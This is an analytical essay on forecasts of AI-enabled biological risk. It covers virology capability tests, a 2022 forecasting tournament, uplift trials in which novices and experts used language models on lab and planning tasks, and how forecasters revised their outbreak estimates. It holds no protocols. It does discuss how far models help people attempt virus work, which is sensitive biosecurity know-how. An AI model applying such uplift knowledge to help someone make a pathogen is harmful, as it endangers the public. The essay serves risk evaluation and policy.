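The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts who took parts of it scored only 22% on average. Zhang and colleagues, who used the test in their own study, explain that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the correct ones. With five statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 32.

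For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalists when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists performed, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

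The summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* doesn't give the dates of the survey, but it says that models reached some of the capabilities "in the months after" it. The median forecast for those capabilities was therefore more than five years too late.

Part of this error may have come from overestimating the virologists. The researchers measured the virologists' performance after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to predict the teams' score as well as the models' progress. Someone who expected the best team to answer 80% of the questions correctly could have chosen a late date even with an accurate view of AI. Virologists in the wet-lab survey greatly overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so a similar mistake about teams of experts is plausible. A separate question about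 the teams' score would have revealed such a mistake.

The threshold is also ambiguous, because the institute's summary describes it as "matching" the top team in one place and "outperforming" it in another. A tie would satisfy only the first. In May 2026, the Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models and called this "on a par" with teams of the top human virologists. A strict judge might therefore still refuse to resolve the question YES. But a tie in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the view that models would not reach the threshold until the 2030s.

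The early date of the check matters more, because a check in 2025 could show that a forecast of 2031 was too late but not that it was too early. The respondents considered 13 scenarios for what LLMs might become able to do, and most expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, models had matched the virologists and had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

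Even good forecasters can expect some capabilities to arrive earlier than their median forecasts. If each of the 13 capabilities had an independent 10% chance of arriving by mid-2025, at least two would arrive by then about 38% of the time. If each had only a 3% chance, which seems closer to what someone with a median in the 2030s would say about the next few months, at least two would arrive about 6% of the time. Real capabilities are also linked, because one better model can reach several at once, and this makes a cluster of early arrivals more likely. The result is still evidence that the respondents underestimated the models, but weaker evidence than an error of more than five years suggests.

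### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in an older and broader set of forecasts. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions resolved so far. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

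| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Some of these results were not very surprising. The domain experts thought the QuALITY outcome almost as likely as not, and outcomes with a 25% chance are not rare. The evidence comes mainly from the four questions together. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 500 based on the domain experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters'. But the questions were closely related, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If the errors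 on any two questions had a correlation of 0.5, the four together would provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. The evidence is also limited because none of the questions was about biology.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The participants therefore underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in two technologies that require people to build physical plants. Two climate questions are too few to show that forecasters will likewise underestimate AI on computer-based tasks and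 overestimate it in the laboratory.

The superforecasters expected less progress than the domain experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. They also gave the lowest forecasts in the wet-lab survey, where low forecasts were most accurate. This fits the suspicion that their advantage there came from a general tendency to expect little change. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

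Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

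For an uplift trial, the no-change rule would predict the same success rate in both groups. In the Active Site trial, that prediction would have been off by 1.4 percentage points, whereas the gap implied by the median forecasts was off by about 16. But the no-change rule would have failed badly on some of the other studies. Nobody could have applied the trend rule to the Active Site trial, because there had been no earlier trial of comparable size.

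### Uplift studies without known forecasts

No advance forecasts are known for the other main uplift studies. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study in which participants planned biological attacks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and Anthropic has run trials of its own models.

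| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in the comparison, in teams of three | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students | Written answers about planning an attack | Small gains with the model, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees without wet-lab experience | Making bacteria produce a protein | 4 of 5 finished with an LLM, 3 of 5 without |
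| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct with LLMs, 5% without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written protocols | Average score of 0.64 with the model, 0.37 without |

The two exercises from 2024 tested models that are now long out of date. In OpenAI's exercise, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The closest thing to a forecast is the Manifold question about "a similar report", but it came after both exercises, and its wording was too loose to show what traders expected of LLMs.

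### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided ten employees into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use ChatGPT o1. Over about three days, each person had to put a ring of DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria, and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Everyone had two attempts.

The uplift depends on which outcome is measured. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it, a risk ratio of 3. After two attempts, the counts were four and three, a ratio of 1.33. A laboratory test then confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without, a ratio of 1.5. The researchers' stated criterion for success was finding proinsulin, but they emphasize how many people finished.

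Chance could explain each of these differences. If ChatGPT had no effect, a lead at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur about a quarter of the time, and a lead at least as large as either of the others would occur about half the time. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results partly reflect that help. The researchers write that the results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but they are equally consistent with no uplift.

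A forecast of a threefold improvement could have passed as correct on the first measure but would have looked far too optimistic on the second. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis tests, because people and conditions vary too much, and instead record in detail where participants make mistakes and how they use the AI. For example, when they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can explain why a study got its result, which a success rate can't. But a study without a main outcome gives forecasters nothing definite to predict, and researchers could easily name one outcome in advance and still record everything else.

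They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift will be visible. The Active Site trial used such tasks, and its low statistical power illustrates the risk of making tasks this hard.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of about the same age as those in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They write that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate, but they describe the confidence interval as one for an odds ratio. The success rates they report, about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, give a risk ratio of about 3.4. The difference of about 12 percentage points is close to the 15 points that the median forecasts implied for the wet-lab trial.

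| Test | With LLMs | Without LLMs | Experts without LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment task (coding) | 77.8% | 16.7% | not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% | not given |

The novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices' time limits varied by task and reached 13 hours for the longest, so the comparison may favor the novices.

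The evidence also comes from few people. Ten people without a scientific background answered the multiple-choice and written questions, including the virology test, over two months. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did the coding and other long tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which the average novice lacks. The effect is too large for these limitations to explain away easily, but a different ten people could have produced a noticeably different ratio on the virology test.

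Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets of tasks in which the LLM group did not do better, and the two groups' scores were statistically similar. It is also the closest in subject to the Active Site trial, because participants have to design work in reverse genetics. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and they suspect this is why the LLMs added little. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. The result therefore doesn't show that LLMs are unhelpful in reverse genetics, but it does suggest that the average uplift may not apply to every task.

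The study did record one kind of prediction, participants' confidence in their own answers. Both groups were badly overconfident. When they claimed to be 100% certain, people with LLMs scored about 45% on average and people without them about 35%. LLMs made participants more confident and somewhat better calibrated. A forecast of uplift would instead predict the difference between the groups, and nobody is known to have made one.

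### Anthropic's trials

Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 also found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this finding contributed to the stricter safety level Anthropic chose for Claude Opus 4. They criticize earlier uplift studies for being very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

Later trials tested people with more training. Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In the 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic did not judge any of the plans fully workable. Both trials measured written work by experts, so their results don't contradict a null result for novices in a laboratory.

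Developers run such trials internally and publish the results in the documents that accompany a new model, so outsiders often don't learn of a trial in time to forecast its result. A developer could solve this by sharing the design with a small panel under a confidentiality agreement and publishing the panel's forecasts with the results.

### Tests, people and laboratories

The available forecasts suggest that people underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate how well novices using them do in a laboratory. The evidence on tests is limited to one virology threshold, a second capability that models have probably reached, and four questions from 2022 that were not about biology. The laboratory evidence comes from a single trial. People also overestimated AI's help in METR's trial of software developers, but that trial was outside biology and its participants were highly skilled.

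Another difference is that the virology and tournament questions were about how fast future models would improve, sometimes years ahead, while the wet-lab question was about models that already existed. Someone can underestimate the speed of progress and still overestimate how much today's models help a beginner, so the errors don't contradict each other and needn't have a common cause.

This is conjecture, but one error may have contributed to the other. The institute had already published the finding that experts were underestimating LLMs by the time it ran the wet-lab survey. Some respondents may have read it and raised their expectations of AI, including its usefulness in a laboratory.

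Even if the pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Forecasters may be too pessimistic about computer work and too optimistic about laboratory work. Or they may underestimate what models can do alone and overestimate how much models help people, wherever they work. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the existing forecasts, because they cover only models working alone on tests and people working in a laboratory.

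Forecasts for Zhang and colleagues' study would have helped to decide between the two explanations, because it tested people working on a screen. With LLMs, about 17% of their answers were correct. A forecast of 8% would have favoured the first explanation, because forecasters would have underestimated how much AI helps people on a screen. A forecast of 40% would have favoured the second.

The missing forecasts also make overestimation look more general than it may be. In the Active Site trial, the LLM group did slightly worse than the internet-only group, so any forecast of a benefit was too high. If the only biology uplift trial with published forecasts had a null result, the record will show overestimation whether or not forecasters overestimate uplift on average. Forecasts of studies that found large effects might have been too low, about right or too high. A correction based on this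 one trial, such as halving every forecast of uplift, could make predictions of the next study worse.

The earlier survey included scenarios in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. If the 2030 to 2040 range applies to these scenarios too, most of those experts did not expect AI to turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists in 2025. The Active Site tasks were easier than building influenza, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that experts who expected too much of AI in the 2025 trial may not expect too much of it in every laboratory task.

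### Forecasts of a repeat

The best test of the pattern would be a new wet-lab trial with newer models, and forecasts for one already exist. In their second survey, Parry and colleagues told respondents the 2025 result, then asked them to predict the LLM group's success rate in a repeat with updated models but the same design, tasks and sample size. The median forecast was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. No such repeat is known to have appeared.

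The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a much narrower range than chance alone would produce. In a group of 77, four successes are 5.2%, five are 6.5% and six are 7.8%, so the result would fall within that range only if exactly five people succeeded. Even if the true rate were 7%, that would happen less than one time in five. The range shows how similar the forecasts were, not how certain each forecaster was, and the forecasters had seen the 2025 result and one another's forecasts before they answered.

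A forecast of 7% amounts to one or two more successes than in 2025, which may be too few. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, compared the advice models gave in the 2025 trial with advice from 2026 models. They report that the newer models avoid several serious mistakes the older ones made and handle badly written prompts better.

They also examined the LLM group's notebooks from the cloning task. Sixty people had requested materials, but only 29 used the right DNA fragments and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. If better advice had led all 60 to use the right fragments and method, and the same share had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. In the trial, a third of the people who completed the cloning task also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 77 would have completed all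 three, or 11%, which is the median forecast for 2030.

This calculation is probably too optimistic about cloning, because people who chose the right fragments in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work. But it also leaves out any improvement in the models' help with the other tasks, which could raise the figure. Either way, correcting one kind of mistake could produce the result forecast for 2030 several years early. If that happened, the forecasters would have overestimated AI's help in 2025, lowered their expectations because of the result, and then underestimated AI's help in the next trial.

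## Did the result change forecasts of biological risk?

Learning the result lowered forecasts of an outbreak slightly, and almost half of the forecasters didn't change theirs. In their first survey, Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, they told respondents the trial's result, showed them one another's forecasts and asked again. Of the original 77 people, 65 answered the second survey.

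"Human-caused" covers accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate attacks. This matters for interpreting the change, because a trial of novices provides almost no information about how often trained staff have accidents.

### Before and after

After learning the result, 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell by a third, though only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

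Although the median forecast fell by a third, the median individual change was zero. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged, and 9 raised them.

Some people probably changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the trial. Few people can estimate a very small risk precisely enough to give the same number twice, and respondents may have heard other news in those three months. If such changes were equally likely in either direction, the nine increases would suggest about nine unrelated decreases, leaving about 17 decreases, from a quarter of the sample, that need another explanation. If increases and decreases had been equally likely and independent, 26 or more of the 35 changes would be decreases only about 0.3% of the time. The forecasts weren't fully independent, because respondents had seen one another's, but a shift this lopsided is unlikely to be just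 noise.

The published medians come from three overlapping samples.

| Sample | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 0.3% in the text, 0.2% according to a note | not surveyed in full |
| The 65 who answered twice | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate about the trial | 0.18% | 0.10% |

The second row is the better measure of the result's effect because it compares the same people before and after. The first row contains a discrepancy. Parry and colleagues write that the median for the full sample was 0.3%, but a note gives 0.2% for all 77 people and 0.3% for the 65. Rounding could be the cause, since 0.25% can be rounded to either figure. If the full sample's median was 0.2%, comparing it with the second survey's 0.2% would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

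### Did accurate forecasters see less risk?

Parry and colleagues also examined whether people who were right about the trial had different views about outbreaks. Before the result, the 15 most accurate respondents gave a median forecast of 0.18%, somewhat lower than in the full sample. But the middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, compared with 0.005% to 1% for all respondents. Because these ranges are wide and overlap so much, we can infer little about a person's view of the risk from their accuracy about the trial.

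The lower median may also be due more to who these 15 people were than to their accuracy. Ten of them were superforecasters. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams found that superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did. A group of mostly superforecasters could therefore have a low median even if accuracy about laboratory trials were unrelated to forecasts of outbreak risk.

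All 15 answered the second survey. Six lowered their forecasts, eight kept them and one raised theirs. The median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, but in a group of 15 the median is one person's answer, so a few revisions near the middle can change it a lot. The 44% fall is therefore not good evidence that accurate forecasters responded more strongly than others.

The numbers of people who changed their forecasts are more informative. Subtracting the 15 more accurate respondents from the full 65 leaves 50, of whom 20 lowered their forecasts, 22 kept them and eight raised them. The share who lowered their forecasts was therefore 40% in both groups. This is surprising, because people whose predictions were further off should have learned more from the trial. The less accurate respondents may have made larger cuts, but Parry and colleagues don't report the sizes of individual changes.

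### What a stronger result would mean

The survey also included conditional forecasts. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models and estimated the risk of an outbreak given different results.

| Assumed success rate on the core tasks | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with LLMs, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Parry and colleagues describe the second row as a fivefold uplift that doubles the risk, though 0.7% is about 2.3 times 0.3%. For the third row, they write only that 50% of "participants" succeeded, which presumably means participants with LLMs. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert also put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached certain capabilities.

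A conditional forecast treats the trial result as evidence of what people outside the laboratory could do with the same models. It doesn't imply that the trial itself would make an outbreak more likely. Someone who would raise their forecast of a 2028 outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% after seeing a 25% success rate believes that this result is about 2.3 times as likely if an outbreak is coming as it is overall. The forecast should also allow for people's reactions, since an alarming result might lead developers to strengthen their safeguards, making the risk smaller than the models' abilities alone would suggest.

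It isn't clear whether these medians come from the first survey or the second. Active Site had wanted respondents to state in advance how different results would change their risk forecasts, which suggests the first. The 0.3% in the top row also matches the first survey's median. But the second scenario describes "still only 5%" of the internet-only group succeeding, which makes more sense if respondents already knew that about 5% of each group had succeeded in 2025. Parry and colleagues also mention a narrower range of answers in the second survey while discussing these forecasts, so they may have asked the questions both times. The 50% scenario refers only to "the RCT" (randomized controlled trial), which could mean the 2025 trial or a repeat.

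### The coherence test

A person's conditional forecasts and overall forecast have to fit together. Let $O$ be an outbreak in 2028 and let $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on be the possible results of a trial, exactly one of which will happen. The laws of probability then require that

$$
P(O) = \sum_i P(R_i)\,P(O \mid R_i)
$$

Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts conditional on each possible study result, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each result is. Suppose a forecaster gives little uplift a 60% probability, moderate uplift 30% and large uplift 10%, and would put the outbreak risk at 0.2%, 0.35% and 0.7% in those cases. Their forecast today should be about 0.3%.

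| Result | Probability | Outbreak risk given the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little uplift | 60% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Moderate uplift | 30% | 0.35% | 0.105% |
| Large uplift | 10% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.295% |

This person's forecast before the trial should be about 0.3%. If they say 0.1%, at least one of their numbers must be wrong, because an average can't be lower than all the numbers that go into it. If they say 0.3% and the trial finds little uplift, they should lower their forecast to 0.2%, as they said they would.

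The test also implies that a forecaster should not expect a trial to raise or lower their estimate on average. A forecaster who expects it to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. In the example, little uplift would lower the forecast by about 0.1 percentage points and large uplift would raise it by about 0.4, but little uplift is six times as likely as large uplift. When every possible change is multiplied by its probability, the total is zero.

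This explains why reassuring results often have small effects. A forecaster who already thought little uplift was the most likely result had mostly taken it into account in their original forecast. But most of the forecasters in the survey had expected LLMs to help much more than they did.

### Why medians can fail the test

The coherence test applies to one person's beliefs, and a group's median forecasts can fail it even when each member's forecasts pass. The table shows three invented forecasters who consider only two possible results, low and high uplift.

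| | Probability of high uplift | Risk if low | Risk if high | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.30% |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.22% |
| Forecaster C | 80% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.80% |
| Median of each column | 60% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.30% |

Each forecaster's overall risk is the correct weighted average. But applying the same formula to the medians gives $0.4 \times 0.2\% + 0.6 \times 0.9\% = 0.62\%$, about twice the actual median of 0.30%, because the medians in the bottom row come from different people. A group of incoherent forecasters can also have medians that look coherent if their mistakes cancel out.

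Even with that warning, the published medians are worth comparing because they don't fit together well. The three conditional medians lie almost on a straight line. The risk would be about 0.2% if nobody succeeded, and it rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of success. If a forecaster's risk estimates follow a straight line, their overall forecast depends only on the average success rate they expect.

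If the conditional forecasts come from the first survey, the median respondent expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed in 2025, and presumably expected at least as much from newer models in 2026. Someone who expected a 27% success rate and agreed with the line would put the overall risk at about 0.74%, more than twice the median respondent's 0.3%. If the conditional forecasts come from the second survey, the median respondent expected a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat, for which the line gives a risk of 0.34%, compared with the median overall forecast of 0.2%.

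Either way, the overall forecasts seem low compared with the conditional ones. Imagining a specific trial result may have made people think harder about AI-enabled attacks and so give higher numbers. This is conjecture, and forecasters like A, B and C could produce the same pattern without making any mistakes.

Medians are enough for one comparison. Suppose every respondent treats 5% of novices succeeding as the lowest possible result and thinks the risk is lowest in that case. A coherent person's overall forecast then can't be below their forecast for that case. If this holds for everyone in a group, it also holds for the group's medians. So if an overall median of 0.2% and a median of 0.3% for the 5% case came from the same people in the second survey, at least some of them would have been incoherent. Rounding might explain the difference, as might respondents who thought that a large uplift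 would lead to much better safeguards.

Answering this question requires the individual responses. For each respondent, Parry and colleagues could use the person's forecast of the repeat's result to estimate a weighted average of their conditional forecasts, then compare it with the overall forecast.

### A limited study or stubborn beliefs?

A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% could be a sensible response to one limited study, or it could show that evidence hardly changes people's beliefs about biological risk.

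Several features of the trial support only a small change in forecasts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most worrying attackers are not novices, citing the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax attacks. On this view, the danger comes from people with some training who lack a particular piece of knowledge, which LLMs may be well suited to supplying. The article also criticizes the trial for blocking email, messaging and forum posts, which a real attacker could use. But the trial blocked them for both groups, so it is unclear whether allowing them would have increased or reduced the measured uplift.

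Suppose a forecaster's 0.3% consists of 0.2% for accidents and skilled attackers and 0.1% for novices with AI. Even a trial that ruled out any danger from novices would lower the forecast only to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but the straight line through the conditional medians also gives a risk of about 0.2% when no novices succeed. If many respondents thought this way, the small change in their overall forecasts would reflect a large change in their estimates of the risk from novices.

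Some think the trial is relevant to more than just novices. METR writes in its post about the trial that the study directly addressed only one way AI could contribute to an attack. But METR adds in a footnote that the result offers useful insights about many others, partly because models' benchmark scores in different fields tend to rise together. A forecaster who agrees should also have become slightly less worried about skilled attackers.

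The forecast was for 2028, when attackers will have newer models than the ones in the trial. How much a 2025 result matters by then depends on why the LLM group did badly. Rodriguez and colleagues describe two interpretations. Some people thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained only through hands-on experience. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The first interpretation would be a reason to keep the forecast lower for years, but if the second is right, better models could soon make the result less reassuring.

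The original coding of the cloning task seemed to support the first interpretation. It counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the correct materials, so the low success rate appeared to come from the hands-on lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues examined the notebooks and found that many of these people had used the wrong DNA fragments. This analysis came out after the second survey, so it can't explain the respondents' answers, but it supports doubts about whether a 2025 result would still apply in 2028.

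Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast novices' ability to complete a full virus rescue, the recovery of infectious virus from genetic material, over several months. Most respondents thought success in the trial's tasks would be strongly correlated with the ability to build an influenza virus. After learning the result, they cut their virus rescue forecasts by notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak, which is the best evidence that they took the trial seriously. A careful forecaster should cut the outbreak forecast less, because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

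Some evidence also suggests that respondents were stubborn. The median forecast for the LLM group had been about five times the actual success rate, but 30 of the 65 people didn't change their outbreak forecast. Some may have had good reasons, such as believing that accidents account for nearly all of the risk. Others may have been unwilling to reconsider, or may have thought that a change as small as 0.1% to 0.08% wasn't worth entering. The less accurate respondents, who had more to learn from the result, were also no more likely than the accurate ones to lower their outbreak forecasts.

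Forecasts of catastrophic biological risk in the 2022 tournament didn't change much either. Williams reports that they stayed within the same order of magnitude after participants spent months sharing and debating their views. But a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% also stays within an order of magnitude, so this standard can't distinguish stubborn forecasters from those who adjusted reasonably. Debate is also a different kind of evidence from a trial, because someone can listen carefully to an argument and still find it unconvincing.

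The conditional forecasts suggest that respondents would change their minds if the evidence were strong enough, since the median more than quadruples between the 5% and 50% scenarios. But people may not respond to a real result as they predicted they would. The 2025 trial made it possible to check this by comparing what each person said they would believe after a result like this one with what they actually believed three months later, but Parry and colleagues don't report that comparison. Without it, the larger change in the virus rescue forecasts makes the first explanation more plausible for the group as a whole, although some of the 30 may well have been stubborn.

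### Why the forecasts moved closer together

The forecasts also converged. In the first survey, the 75th percentile was 200 times the 25th, a far larger difference than the change in the median after the result. Parry and colleagues report that the range was notably narrower in the second survey, and suggest this was because respondents had seen both the trial's result and one another's predictions.

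Everyone saw both the trial result and the other forecasts, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the change. Someone who had answered 5% might have lowered their forecast because novices did badly in the laboratory, or because most other people had answered less than 1%. Seeing other people's answers could have brought forecasts together even without the trial, and would make the narrower range weaker evidence that the group was right.

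Dropouts may also have narrowed the range of forecasts. Twelve people, none of them among the 15 most accurate, didn't answer the second survey. If several of them had given extreme forecasts, the range would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. Comparing the first and second forecasts of the 65 who stayed would remove this problem.

Copying probably doesn't explain the fall in the median, though. If people had only moved towards the median, they would have come from both sides of it, so there should have been roughly as many increases as decreases. Instead, there were nine increases and 26 decreases. The trial's result is the most obvious reason for the difference, although other news during those three months could have contributed.

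To separate the effects, researchers could randomly divide the forecasters into four groups before the second survey. One group would see only the trial's result, another only the other forecasts, a third both and a fourth neither. The fourth group would show how much answers change when people repeat the survey after three months. With 65 people, each group would have about 16 members, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

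## Can such forecasts settle disputes about AI and biological weapons?

Forecasts can settle a dispute about how much AI improves laboratory skill if both sides write down what they expect a trial to find and the trial is large enough to distinguish between their predictions. They can't settle how likely a biological attack is, because that also depends on who would attempt one, whether they could get the materials and whether anyone would stop them.

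### The charge of speculation

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, ask whether anyone has a sound account of how AI would make a biological attack more likely, and whether researchers have tested it well. They conclude that the research is new, "often speculative in nature" and sometimes unclear about its methods. One of their examples is an exercise by Soice and colleagues (2023), in which three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group used only the internet, so the exercise could not show whether the students would have found the same information online without chatbots.

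Peppin and colleagues also object that such studies cover only an early part of the path to an attack. Someone with a plan still has to make, grow, test and release the pathogen. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that linked better access to information with success at those later stages.

They complain that nobody has tested the claims properly, which leaves open the possibility that someone could. They ask for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and they write that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Research on terrorism has already faced the harsher criticism that its claims are too vague to test at all. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quotes a description of much of that literature as "rather vague and imprecise predictions", and says that forecasts are clearer.

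Sceptics can be just as vague. Peppin and colleagues call biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but they give no date or probability. The null result of the Active Site trial fits that view, but a trial in which 15% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 7% without would fit it too, because a sceptic could still call the danger a future one. Neither result would therefore give the view much support.

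### Putting both sides on record

Suppose that before the 2025 trial a worried forecaster had given an 80% chance that at least 12 of the 77 people in the LLM group would complete the core tasks, and a sceptic had given it 5%. Only four people did. The worried forecaster had given a 20% chance to a result below 12, and the sceptic 95%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be about 83% confident that the sceptic is the better guide. If 12 or more had succeeded, that person should have been about 94% confident in the worried forecaster instead. Neither result would settle the dispute, but either forecaster could have lost credibility.

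In their survey, Parry and colleagues collected forecasts that could be proved wrong in this way, but they published only group summaries, and no individual has to defend a group median. To settle a public dispute, the people arguing would have to publish forecasts under their own names.

They would also have to say what a result implies about the risk of an attack. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the Active Site trial, did this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In the scenario, a randomized trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make influenza virus, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If both happened and nobody strengthened safeguards, Righetti's estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15%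 to 1.0%. The corresponding medians from the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work were 0.1% and 0.6%.

The Active Site trial comes close to testing the first condition, since most of its participants were STEM undergraduates. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups was 6.9 percentage points in favour of LLMs, so a gain of 10 points on those tasks is hard to reconcile with the data. The comparison is rough. Influenza is harder to build than the virus in the trial, but a determined person could spend longer on it than the trial's eight weeks.

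Even a trial that met the condition would leave most of the argument about risk unsettled. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them. The second range spans a factor of more than 80, even though it assumes that AI has reached both thresholds. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about things no laboratory trial measures, such as how many capable people would try.

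### Would experts be better participants?

One objection to the trial is that novices are the wrong people to test, because experts can make better use of a new model and may benefit from it sooner. If so, policymakers who wait for novices to succeed will get their warning late.

The reply is that there are far more novices. Righetti's model gives rough numbers for three groups. The last two columns show the size of each group multiplied by the share of its members who could make a virus in a laboratory.

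| Group | People | Able to make a virus now | Able with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in wet-lab biology | 150,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 200,000 | 2.2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 200,000 | 2 million |

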